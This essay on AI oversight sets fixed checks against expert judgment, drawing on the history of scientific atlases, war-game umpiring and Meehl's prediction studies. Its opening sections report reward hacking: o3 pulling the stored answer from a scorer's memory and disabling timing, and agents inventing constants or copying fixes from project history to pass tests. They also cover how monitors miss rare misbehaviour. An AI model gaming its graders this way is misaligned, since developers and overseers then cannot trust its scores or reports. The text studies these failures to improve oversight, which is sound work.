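# Mechanical objectivity versus trained judgment in AI oversight

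## What is at issue and the terms needed to follow it

Mechanical objectivity is the ideal of keeping personal judgment out of a result by following a fixed procedure or letting a machine do the recording. Trained judgment is the ideal of relying on an experienced expert, who may interpret, select and correct. In *Objectivity*, the historians Daston and Galison (2007) used both ideals to describe how makers of scientific atlases worked. People who oversee AI systems face much the same choice between letting a program grade what a system did and having someone who knows the field read the work.

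The two ways of grading can give opposite verdicts on the same piece of work. In a test described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A scoring program compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer and timed it. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the answer already computed there and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish, so the scorer recorded a correct answer produced in almost no time. Anyone who knows this kind of code can tell from reading it that it skips the computation. When METR asked o3 whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

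METR's staff used scores as well as reading to find such cases. On one set of research tasks, they first read the runs with anomalously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run of the same kind of task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and had not produced a suspicious score.

Later models did similar things. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had passed automatic tests. In one run, the agent knew the first six characters of the right answer and made up a constant so that its calculation would produce them. More often, agents copied the fix from the project's stored history. On one coding benchmark, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating was 73% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1, and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not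 attribute the drop to better alignment, since the agents' access to project history and the internet may also have changed.

### Where oversight happens

Oversight means checking whether what an AI system produces or does matches what its users and developers intended. A grader is the program, model or person that assigns the verdict or score. Grading happens during training, in tests before release, and while the system is in use, and a wrong verdict causes different harm at each stage.

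In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. There are too many attempts for people to read, so programs and other models do most of the grading. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that passing a test is only a proxy for working code. If a cheat passes, training strengthens the cheating, so a grading error at this stage changes the model itself. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking.

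Before release, developers and outside testers grade a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Automatic tests do most of this grading, and AI models and staff read some of the runs. The result can depend on how the testers treat cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, where length is the working time a human would need. Counting detected cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave over 270 hours. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

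Once a system is in use, there is usually no stored answer to compare its output with, so developers rely on monitors. These are automated systems that read an agent's actions and often its reasoning, and flag suspect conduct for people to review. METR was somewhat reassured by the incidents OpenAI had found by monitoring its internal use. Misbehaviour that a monitor misses may continue.

### Graders from rule-bound to free

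Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and humans. For the choice between mechanical objectivity and trained judgment, it is more useful to order graders by how much freedom they have. Epstein's *Thumb on the scale* (2026) borrows such an ordering from war games, whose umpires have long worked anywhere between following a strict rulebook and deciding freely.

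The most rule-bound form of oversight is the fixed check, which is ordinary code such as a unit test or an exact match with a stored answer. It is fast and inexpensive, and anyone can rerun it, but it can accept bad work or reject good work. The scorer in METR's kernel task accepted a cheat, while a checker that Anthropic's engineers describe rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After they repaired this and other faults in the benchmark and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

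An AI judge with a rubric is a language model that grades by a written list of criteria. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting cheating, under which the judge looks for changes to test files, writes to the file that holds the score, and copying from the folder with the solution. Fetching the answer from outside by any route counts as cheating, but reading general documentation does not. The judge returns pass, fail or not applicable.

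An AI judge can also work without a rubric. METR's early monitor was a Claude model that had no list of what counts as cheating. METR asked it to look for cheating or "hacky" ways to get a high score, point to where they occurred, and estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated on purpose.

Human graders vary in the same way. An expert with a checklist decides case by case, but within set categories. Luo and colleagues, for instance, distinguish unearned passes from confirmed cheating, which requires evidence of a mechanism, intent, and an actual or attempted effect on the grade. Two of them sorted 39 runs into these categories by hand to check their AI judges. An expert has the most freedom when reading a transcript, the full record of an agent's run, and following whatever looks odd. This is slow. METR (2025) reports manual review of 2,690 transcripts for a dataset of 10,919.

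The ordering is only rough, because graders differ in how much of their freedom they use. Epstein replayed 378 player actions from an AI-refereed exercise with the same die rolls, changing only how the referee set the difficulty of each action. In one version, the rulebook proposed a number and an AI judge could adjust it. Given the same instructions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the rulebook's number in 92.9% of rulings, while Anthropic's Opus 5 kept it in 16.4%.

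### Why an AI judge fits neither ideal

In some respects an AI judge looks like a machine in the old sense. It runs unattended, no single person's taste decides the individual case, and it works at scale. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in five weeks.

But an AI judge has to interpret. Some tasks require the agent to reproduce something already public, so reading the original may be legitimate work. Under the cheating rubric above, the judge must then "decide from what the instruction asks for". No rule settles whether the reading was legitimate, so the judge has to form a view of what the task's author wanted. An expert would do the same, but with years of practice in the field and a record of past calls that colleagues can examine.

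An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same case. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put the same 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the one the same model gave most often for that comparison. Many comparisons came out the same nearly every time, while a few were close to a coin toss. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers on purpose and the models are now old, so the average is no guide to how current judges handle clear cases. Epstein's experiment used models from 2026, and their consistency depended heavily on how much freedom they had. On a second run, judges changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when they started from the rulebook's number and 14% to 16% when they set the number on their own. Epstein has not yet tested whether the same is true when models grade AI work.

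Turning off a judge's randomness reduced the inconsistency in Yagubyan's tests but did not eliminate it. A deeper difficulty is that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. So even a judge that repeated itself perfectly would be following a procedure that nobody had written down or chosen. Mechanical objectivity requires a rule that other people can inspect, as well as repeatable results.

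### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a grading measures what it is meant to measure. A grader can be reliable without being valid. For example, METR's scoring program could accept the same fake kernel every time, which would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

AI judges can fail in this way too. Norman and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, but noticeably favoured an answer because of its position. Qwen's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Several stronger models showed almost no position bias, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 points. A developer who checked only whether a judge repeats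 its choices would not notice this bias.

Validity also depends on what the grading is for. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in late 2025 that when a test is supposed to measure ability, what matters is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. Whether the model meant to cheat is a separate question, but it may matter to someone looking for misbehaviour, meaning conduct against the intentions of users or developers. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were there. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it was not clearly cheating. Unlike a fixed check, an expert can notice and report this ambiguity, but the expert's reading does not remove it. The two authors who labelled 39 runs for Luo and colleagues disagreed about 5 of them even on the plain question of whether the agent had earned its pass, and across all their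 disagreements the same person was always harsher.

### Rare cases

Three more terms apply when a grader's job is to catch bad cases. The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the grader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are bad, which depends on the cases, not on the grader.

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain misbehaviour. A monitor with a 90% hit rate flags 9 of the 10. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,990. Reviewers then get about 109 flags, of which 9 are correct, or roughly one in twelve.

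An expert who instead read 200 transcripts at random, and never made a mistake, would probably find none of the bad ones. Each bad transcript has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%, and the chance of finding at least one is 18%. To raise that to 90%, the expert would have to read a little over 2,000 transcripts.

The table keeps the same monitor and the same expert and changes only the base rate.

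| Base rate | Bad cases in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Chance that 200 random transcripts include a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18% |
| 0.7% | 70 | 63 | 99 | 39% | 76% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% | 98% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The middle rows are close to reported rates. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and may have missed some. Rogero cites an analysis by the research group Transluce in which nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe misconduct, such as flagrantly overstating success or weakening a review process. Benchmarks for monitors are closer to the bottom row. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that their builders set the share of bad cases far above anything in real use, so a monitor that scores well on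 them can still raise many false alarms later. In practice, reviewers' time limits how many false alarms a monitor may raise. One earlier set-up that the paper describes allowed for human review of 2% of runs, which is again 200 out of 10,000.

For rare misbehaviour, the expert does much better reading the monitor's 109 flags than 200 random transcripts, but only if the monitor can recognise that kind of misbehaviour. If its hit rate for some new kind is close to zero, the flags will not contain it, while a random sample might. Hit rates are also hard to know outside an experiment, because calculating them requires a count of the cases nobody caught. When METR compared its monitor with its search for anomalous scores on one set of runs, both found the same two cheats, the monitor found two more, and the score search found one other. METR could not tell how many both had missed.

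Several kinds of evidence are relevant, and each shows something different. Histories of other sciences show why people moved between rules and judgment. Contests with a known outcome measure who is right more often, while agreement studies measure reliability but not validity. Expert reviews of work that has passed its tests show which faults the tests missed. Experiments on gaming show how well a grader works once the graded party adapts to it. Planted faults give a true hit rate, but only for the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. Incident records contain real misbehaviour, but only what was discovered. Release decisions show which graders developers rely on when they have to choose.

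## What the histories of scientific atlases and war games show

Scientists disagreed about rules and judgment long before AI systems existed, and many of them explained their reasons in the prefaces of scientific atlases. These atlases are books of pictures, often very large, that show the members of a field what its objects look like. There are atlases of bones, flowers, fossils, X-rays and the tracks of subatomic particles. Daston and Galison (1992) explain in *The Image of Objectivity* why the sciences needed them. No two livers are quite alike, so a published picture gives anatomists who have dissected different livers a common object to discuss. Beginners learn from it what to look for, and experienced workers return to it to keep that skill fresh.

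The maker of an anatomical atlas has to decide which liver to draw, and whether to draw it exactly as it is. Besides mechanical objectivity and trained judgment, Daston and Galison describe an older ideal that guided this decision, truth-to-nature. Its followers drew the general type of an organ rather than an individual specimen.

### Drawing the ideal skeleton

Bernhard Albinus, a professor of anatomy at Leiden, took great care over the atlas of bones and muscles he published in 1747. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, then checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. He set up two grids in front of the skeleton and had the artist copy the contents of each square onto a plate ruled in the same way. Albinus had picked the skeleton because it was male, of middling height and well proportioned, but where he still found a fault, he corrected it in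 the engravings, as a portrait painter would.

Albinus saw no conflict between measuring a skeleton exactly and improving on it in the drawing. As Daston and Galison reconstruct his view, the perfect skeleton was as real as any particular one, even if no single body contained it. Only an anatomist who had studied many bodies in detail could draw it.

Goethe, a naturalist as well as a poet, argued that comparing a long series of cases and extracting what they share protects against personal error better than faithfully recording a single case. What someone sees on one occasion depends on mood, light, weather and how the object is handled. He therefore regarded judgment as a precaution against subjectivity, the reverse of what many scientists thought a century later.

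The method depended heavily on who was judging. Galison, in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, calls it "ideal sight" and says that only a sage could succeed at it. A 2008 American Scientist review of the 2007 book adds that people expected independent gentlemen to have the necessary insight and taste, and working artists to take direction from them.

Some makers did draw individual specimens. William Hunter said he had drawn the bodies in his atlas of the pregnant womb (1774) exactly as he saw them. He did this because he liked the elegance of the natural object, not because he was worried about bias, and he conceded that a figure composed from several bodies could be more precise. He also injected spirits into one womb to raise it to roughly the shape it had when he first opened the abdomen.

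### Why scientists came to distrust the choice

By the mid-nineteenth century, atlas makers had begun to worry about decisions that Albinus had made with confidence, and some worried about their artists. For a medical atlas of 1901, E. Ponfick had the outlines of the organs traced on a glass plate mounted over the body and transferred to paper. He then measured the distances again and compared the colours himself.

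Experts were a less obvious source of distortion. Walter Fitch, who illustrated many Victorian books on plants, joked in 1869 that an artist who drew an abnormal orchid faithfully might upset some authority's favourite theory. The joke contains a serious argument against letting experts select specimens, because someone who decides which ones are typical can leave out those that contradict a theory, unintentionally and without anyone else finding out. Hermann Pagenstecher and Carl Centus, who published an atlas of eye diseases in 1875, admitted that an investigator's own ideas often slipped into the drawing. They kept theoretical conclusions out of their text for the same reason.

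"Let nature speak for itself" became the motto of the new attitude. Following it took discipline, because scientists had to publish specimens with their flaws, say little about them, and leave pictures uncorrected even where a small change would have made them clearer. Alexander Bruce left all lines and labels off the plates of his atlas of the spinal cord (1901), although they would have helped readers find the cells. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased tissue in 1927, advised colleagues to hand their specimens over for "purely mechanical" reproduction. He left the torn edges of the tissue visible in his plates, partly to show that he had not retouched them.

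Machines appealed to scientists because machines have no theories to defend. The mathematician Charles Babbage had already praised machinery as a check on human inattention, idleness and dishonesty. Daston and Galison stress that scientists saw restraint as a moral duty and lapsing into interpretation as a fault of character. In their account, photography did not start the change, since objections to idealised specimens came before photographs were common in medical atlases. Scientists also used tracings and automatic recorders to avoid influencing the result.

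Atlas makers who chose photographs over drawings knew that they were giving something up. Christeller granted that drawings had many advantages and that the colours in his photographic plates were crude, but he thought photographs far superior as proof. Galison (2015) concludes more generally that objectivity is one scientific virtue among others, and that it can conflict with accuracy, precision and even truth. The same applies when a developer picks a grader for an AI system. A fixed check keeps the developer's preferences out of each verdict, which is a good reason to use one, but it does not ensure that the verdicts are correct.

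### Worthington's splashes

The British physicist Arthur Worthington used both methods to study the same phenomenon. In 1875 he began studying how drops of liquid splash when they hit a surface, which happens far too quickly for the eye to follow. *The Splash of a Drop*, a lecture he gave in 1894, describes his procedure. He let a drop fall in near darkness and lit it with a very short electric spark. The image stayed on his eye long enough for him to draw it. He then released another drop of the same size from the same height and set the spark to go off slightly later. By repeating this, he divided the splash of a mercury drop, which lasts about a twentieth of a second, into 30 stages. The drop shoots out about 24 rays, which join in pairs to form a ring with 12 lobes, before the liquid draws together and rises in a column.

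No two drops behaved quite the same way, so Worthington made many drawings of each stage and chose a set that formed a continuous sequence. His theory of how surface tension shapes the liquid guided his choice. He warned his audience that the series was "not a mechanical record" and came from a fallible historian.

Weeks before the lecture, Worthington and his colleague R. S. Cole had managed to photograph splashes. The photographs agreed with the drawings in many details but showed much less regular splashes. Worthington went back to his original drawings and found that he had recorded many lopsided splashes. He had left them out, partly because the same irregularity never appeared twice. He said that an observer's mind fills with an ideal splash, an "Auto-Splash", which may never occur.

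Worthington also found that people fail to see irregularity. When he projected one of the photographs for an instant, most viewers said they had seen a symmetrical star, and were surprised when they could study it in steady light. He suspected that an observer attends to a part where the rays are evenly spaced, imagines the rest, and assumes that any missing ray was one he did not see properly. On several occasions Worthington watched a splash while the camera photographed it and wrote down "quite regular", but the photographs showed that it was not. He acknowledged that it was hard to see well in a pitch-dark room.

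Someone who reads transcripts for signs of misbehaviour is often looking for the kind of thing Worthington discarded, an oddity that does not recur in the same form. A reader with a firm idea of a normal run could make either of his mistakes, by dismissing an odd step as an accident or by not noticing it at all. More experience would not necessarily help, since Worthington had been watching splashes for almost twenty years.

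Daston and Galison (2007) make the episode more dramatic than Worthington did. *Objektivität*, the German edition of their book, opens with the photographs as a shock that converted him and led him to reject his perfect drawings. In the printed lecture, he introduces the photographs as the kind of independent confirmation that would help any observer's account, and says they have so far revealed only a few new points. One was that the arms of the splash rise and subside several times while the drop is sinking, which helped to explain why he had counted different numbers of arms. The photographs contradicted the symmetry in his drawings but supported much of the sequence.

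Worthington still needed judgment when he used a camera. In *A Study of Splashes*, Worthington (1908) explains that each photograph in a series shows a different drop. The series makes sense only if every drop goes through the same changes, and he knew that they did not do so exactly. A drop wobbles after it leaves its cup, so it may be long or flat when it lands. The timing could also be off by up to two thousandths of a second. In one test with a solid ball, two photographs came about a six-hundredth of a second early. The spark in those pictures was larger and brighter than in the others, and Worthington understood the equipment well enough to recognize this as a sign that it had held too much charge, so he could correct for the error.

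### What mechanical pictures left out

A photograph shows one specimen without marking which features are typical of its kind and which are peculiar to that individual. Early photographs were also blurred and lacked colour. A reader with a different specimen might get less help from one than from a good drawing. Readers bought atlases to learn how to classify specimens, so atlas makers could not simply publish unsorted images of individuals.

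Francis Galton tried to use photography to produce a picture of a criminal type that didn't depend on an artist's imagination. He exposed a single photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals in turn, so that common features would add up and individual ones would fade. But Galton still had to decide whose portraits belonged together and how long to expose each one, so the method moved his judgment to an earlier step, where it was harder to see.

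In medicine the difficulty was serious, since a doctor needs to know whether an unusual picture means disease. Rudolf Grashey, whose atlas of normal X-rays first came out in 1905, listed the ways in which an honest X-ray can mislead:

- Some parts of the body leave no trace on the plate, and some marks on the plate match nothing that an anatomist can find.
- A small movement of the tube or the patient makes some outlines disappear and others appear.
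- The picture flattens a solid body and distorts it. A doctor can learn the distortions from X-rays of a skeleton with metal tags on its parts.
- Healthy people differ so much that no single picture can stand for the normal.

For the last of these, Grashey collected striking but harmless rarities and published them as what he called wanted posters. A doctor who had studied them would be less likely to mistake a healthy oddity for an illness. In the terms used for graders, he was trying to lower the false-alarm rate. He could not write down a rule for where normal variation ended, so he showed readers its outer edges.

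American surgeons had a more urgent reason to care, because patients had begun to bring X-rays to court in malpractice suits, and juries tended to believe photographs. Surgeons knew that a careless or dishonest operator could make a deformity look worse by placing the plate badly. Their proposals all added people to a process that was supposed to work without them. Some wanted sworn witnesses to how the picture had been made, and others wanted experts to explain it to the court. In 1900 the American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to learn to read X-rays themselves.

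### The trained eye

In the twentieth century some atlas makers stopped apologising for judgment and began to teach it. Frederic and Erna Gibbs hoped that their 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings would teach readers to see at a glance what others had taken many hours to find. They recommended measurements and numerical indices wherever possible, but thought the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which comes only from complete familiarity with the material.

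In 1952, the physicist Patrick Blackett wrote the foreword to an atlas of cosmic-ray photographs taken in cloud chambers, where passing particles leave visible trails. He told newcomers to study many examples of every known kind of event, because only someone who can recognise them all will notice an unknown one.

Blackett's reason for trusting experts is the most relevant to AI oversight of those the atlas makers gave. Nobody can write a fixed check for misbehaviour that nobody has imagined, but a reader who knows the ordinary cases well may still notice a strange one. This depends on the ordinary cases staying the same long enough for someone to learn them. Particles behaved the same way in 1952 as in 1932, but AI developers release new models every few months, so an expert's sense of what a normal transcript looks like can go out of date.

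Albinus had claimed to know the perfect form behind the specimens, whereas the Gibbses, who relied on trained judgment, claimed only a skill in telling cases apart that a student could acquire through practice. *Picturing Objectivity* (2006) describes scientists who now openly used intuition, expertise and even the unconscious. Hand drawing came back in some fields. The reviewer in American Scientist mentions that scientists preferred it to photography for diagrams of brain lesions and maps of the Moon's surface.

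Daston and Galison's view of this change seems to have shifted. Their 1992 essay describes atlas makers who distrusted themselves, published a range of individual cases and left readers to work out what was normal, which the essay calls a precarious compromise. By their 2007 book, they had made trained judgment an ideal in its own right. The essay says of Christeller that accuracy had to be sacrificed to objectivity, but a section title in the book's chapter on trained judgment says it must not be.

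Trained judgment is hard for outsiders to check. Another laboratory can repeat a measurement from written instructions, but it needs someone with similar training to repeat a diagnosis made at a glance. If the two diagnoses differ, there may be no written rule for deciding between them.

### Umpires in war games

Military war games moved from rules towards judgment for a more practical reason than the atlas makers had. The atlas makers had found that readers could not tell from mechanical pictures what was normal. In a war game, the players give orders to their forces, and an umpire decides what the orders achieve. According to Epstein's brief history, umpires of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel in the 1820s used tables and dice to work out the effect of, say, a cannon firing on a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires ruled from their own judgment, because the rules were too slow for real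 operations.

Free umpiring introduced its own biases and never replaced the tables. The US Naval War College's war-gaming handbook still describes both methods. Rigid umpiring follows fixed rules and data, which reduces the umpire's bias but also makes the game less flexible. Free umpiring relies on the umpire's professional experience. Semi-rigid umpiring combines the two by letting the lead umpire change or overrule the result the rules produce. In a 2026 experiment, Epstein applied these arrangements to AI judges.

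Courts have considered something similar. *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* quotes a reformer who wanted an "objective measure of risk" for people accused of crimes, which judges would then adjust using their own judgment. A mixed system like this records what the rule would have decided, so anyone can check how often, and in whose favour, the human departed from it. Free umpiring produces no rule-based decision to compare with the umpire's ruling.

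War gamers have also looked for ways to discipline judgment without replacing it. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on whether war games are valid, argues that the umpire is the dominant player, since whoever decides how moves turn out controls what everyone else sees. He therefore wants analysts to study umpires' behaviour as closely as players'. A study of failed games describes the "hand wave", in which events break the rules because umpires have lost track of their own assumptions. It recommends writing down the main assumptions behind each ruling. Other handbooks advise rotating the umpires, or having several people estimate the odds separately and reveal them simultaneously, so that nobody follows the most senior person.

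Most atlas makers relied on self-control, whereas these safeguards, such as a written reason or an independent second estimate, let somebody else catch the error. But much of this is advice from practitioners, who still argue about it. Epstein proposes that AI evaluators adopt it but offers no historical evidence that games with these safeguards produced better rulings. Such evidence would be hard to find, because the battles in the games were never fought and the rulings can't be checked against what the cannon would really have done.

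### Objections and limits

The dates in the atlas history do not fit well with a sequence in which experts ruled, machines replaced them, and experts came back. In 1733, William Cheselden had his artists draw bones with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image onto a surface for tracing. Grashey was teaching doctors to interpret X-rays more than twenty years before Christeller urged anatomists not to work on the picture themselves. Field guides to birds and plants still show an ideal member of each species, according to the review in American Scientist. Daston and Galison largely accept this, writing in the preface to their book that new alignments mark the history more than breaks do. The history therefore provides no general law for predicting how AI oversight will develop, and no reason to think that a developer who relies on fixed checks today is simply at an early stage.

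A second objection is that atlases are a selected source. Daston and Galison say they chose them partly because the conflict is so sharp there. An atlas has to characterise a whole class of things, which is very difficult if interpretation is banned. A ban would do much less harm in a field that only needs to record when a star crosses a wire. The disappointment with mechanical pictures is therefore most relevant to tasks that require someone to recognise a kind, such as disease or deceit, and has little bearing on tasks where a program can look up a stored answer. Ambrosio (2015), in *Objectivity and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation*, credits the atlas work with opening new lines of inquiry but thinks some of its suggestions about visual practice need further investigation.

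Other fields pursued objectivity in other ways. Some mathematicians, physicists and philosophers tried to state science purely as logical relations, without pictures or ordinary language. Medical researchers developed trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows who received the treatment. Social scientists turned to statistics, which historians consider as important a route to objectivity as images. Theodore Porter has studied why institutions adopt numerical rules.

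Astronomers corrected for observers' bias in a way that has no real counterpart in the atlases. Observers had to press a button at the moment a star crossed a wire, and some tended to press early while others pressed late. Because each person's error was fairly constant, an observatory could keep the human observer and subtract the measured error, a correction called the personal equation. The same method could work for an expert reviewer or an AI judge that is always too harsh by about the same amount, but not for one whose errors change from case to case.

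Case histories are good evidence of why people changed their methods, because those people often wrote down their reasons. The histories also show the drawbacks of the changes, such as Christeller's poor colours or Bruce's unlabelled plates. Prefaces are less reliable evidence of what atlas makers did. Hunter said he drew what he saw, but he had first injected the specimen. Christeller wanted reproduction without human interference, yet he supervised his photographers and engravers throughout and gave them detailed instructions.

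We cannot tell from these histories whether rules or experts were right more often. To find out, we would need both methods to judge the same set of cases with known answers. The Gibbses wrote that a trained eye often does better than any index, but they supported this with an analogy about telling groups of people apart by sight and gave no count of correct diagnoses. Worthington came closer, since he recorded the same splashes by eye and by camera. But he mentions only "several cases" in which his eye was wrong and does not say how many splashes he judged correctly, so we cannot work out an error rate. He was also asking whether one particular splash was regular, a question that heavily favors the camera.

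## Contests between experts and formulas where the outcome is known

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which made a simple kind of contest famous. An expert and a formula use the same facts about the same people to predict something about them, such as whether a parolee will stay out of jail. Researchers then score both sets of predictions against what happened, a check that atlas makers and war gamers did not have.

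Meehl separated collecting facts from combining them. He called a prediction clinical if a person combined the facts in their head, perhaps after talking with colleagues, and mechanical if a fixed procedure such as an equation combined them. Experts may collect the facts for either kind. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient seems withdrawn can go into the equation as a number, as long as the equation treats that number the same way for every patient. Meehl therefore asked for less than the strictest atlas makers, who also wanted to keep interpretation out of the record.

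### How often each side wins

By 1954, about 20 studies had compared experts with formulas, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached almost the same conclusion in *Science* in 1989, from nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences. Grove and Meehl reported almost the same result from 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

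*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, the two performed about equally well. Formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts. Experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview, where one might have expected human insight to help most.

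Later meta-analyses also found that formulas predicted better than experts. One covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found formulas 13% more accurate in its most stringent sample. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It measured success by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. For job performance, the formulas' correlation was more than 50% higher than that of the experts, some of whom knew the job and the organisation well. That figure is not comparable with the 10% and 13%, because a large relative gain in a low correlation can mean a modest gain in correct decisions.

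Formulas have a weaker record in medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that tested a diagnostic rule against doctors, for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and malaria. In 36 of the studies' 46 comparisons, patients cleared by the rule turned out to be ill about as often as patients cleared by doctors, and in 9 of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more illness than doctors did in 8 comparisons. In the other 2, it missed less illness but raised more false alarms.

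Much of the difference between doctors and rules came from their different thresholds. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients, 7% had a clot in the lungs. Doctors caught 71% of the clots and wrongly flagged 31% of the patients without one. A checklist called the PERC rule caught 96% but wrongly flagged 75%. Which is better depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan, and accuracy figures can't determine that. A developer setting a monitor's threshold faces the same choice.

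The doctors may have done well partly because they saw the patient in person and could use more than the few items in the rule. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they also had to record a set list of facts, which may have made their judgment more systematic. The studies' weaknesses probably do not explain the result. Researchers often applied the rule afterwards, when they may already have known the diagnosis, but that would have favored the rule.

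### Goldberg's rule for psychiatric profiles

Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using only their profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire scored on 11 scales. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, while neurosis was the usual name for milder conditions such as severe anxiety. The 861 patients came from seven groups of hospital and clinic cases, and each had a clear diagnosis of one or the other. Meehl chose this task because psychologists believed the answer lay in the pattern of the whole profile, which would mean that adding up separate scales should work badly.

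The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a sum that worked well:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The formula adds a patient's scores on three scales, which are L (how far people deny ordinary faults), paranoia (Pa) and schizophrenia (Sc). It then subtracts the scores for hysteria (Hy) and for a mixture of anxiety and obsession (Pt). A total of 45 or more counts as psychotic, and a lower total counts as neurotic. A patient who scores 55, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 60 and 65 on the other two gets 200 − 125 = 75, which counts as psychotic. A patient who scores 45, 55 and 65 on the first three and 75 and 80 on the other two gets 165 − 155 = 10, which counts as neurotic.

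Goldberg's rule was right about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the average psychologist and 67% for the best. But it only works for patients already known to have one of the two conditions it distinguishes, the group Goldberg designed it for. The population average on every scale is 50, so a person with average scores would get 150 − 100 = 50 and be classified as psychotic.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared several ways of making the diagnosis.

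| Method | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighting of all 11 scales | 0.46 |
| Goldberg's rule | 0.44 |
| Best single psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist's ratings | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

In one of the seven groups of patients, the typical psychologist did better than the rule, reaching 0.43 compared with 0.39. But none of the 29 psychologists matched the rule across all the patients.

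### Formulas fitted to an expert's own judgments

Goldberg's rule depended on knowing the true diagnoses of many patients, and often nobody has such a record. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Goldberg wanted to know whether a formula could improve such a psychologist's predictions without any outcome data.

Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of the 29 psychologists. He used regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, and then used those weights to rate the patients. He used the actual diagnoses only afterwards, to compare the formula's accuracy with the psychologist's.

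The formula beat the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases when it was tested on the same profiles used to build it. When the researcher built each formula from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it still won 72% of the time, so its advantage did not depend on reusing the profiles.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get bored, tired, ill or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. The formula applies the expert's usual weights every time. But it also discards anything valid in the expert's thinking that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a combination of two scores that means more than either alone. Whether the formula wins depends on which of these matters more, and an equation from earlier research on judgment lets us calculate both:

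accuracy of the expert = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The terms, with their values for a typical psychologist, are:

- Rₑ (0.46) is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis.
- Rₛ (0.77) is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's own ratings.
- G (0.68) is how closely those two weighted sums agree.
- C (0.08) is how far the rest of the psychologist's judgment, which no weighted sum reproduces, is related to the rest of the diagnosis.

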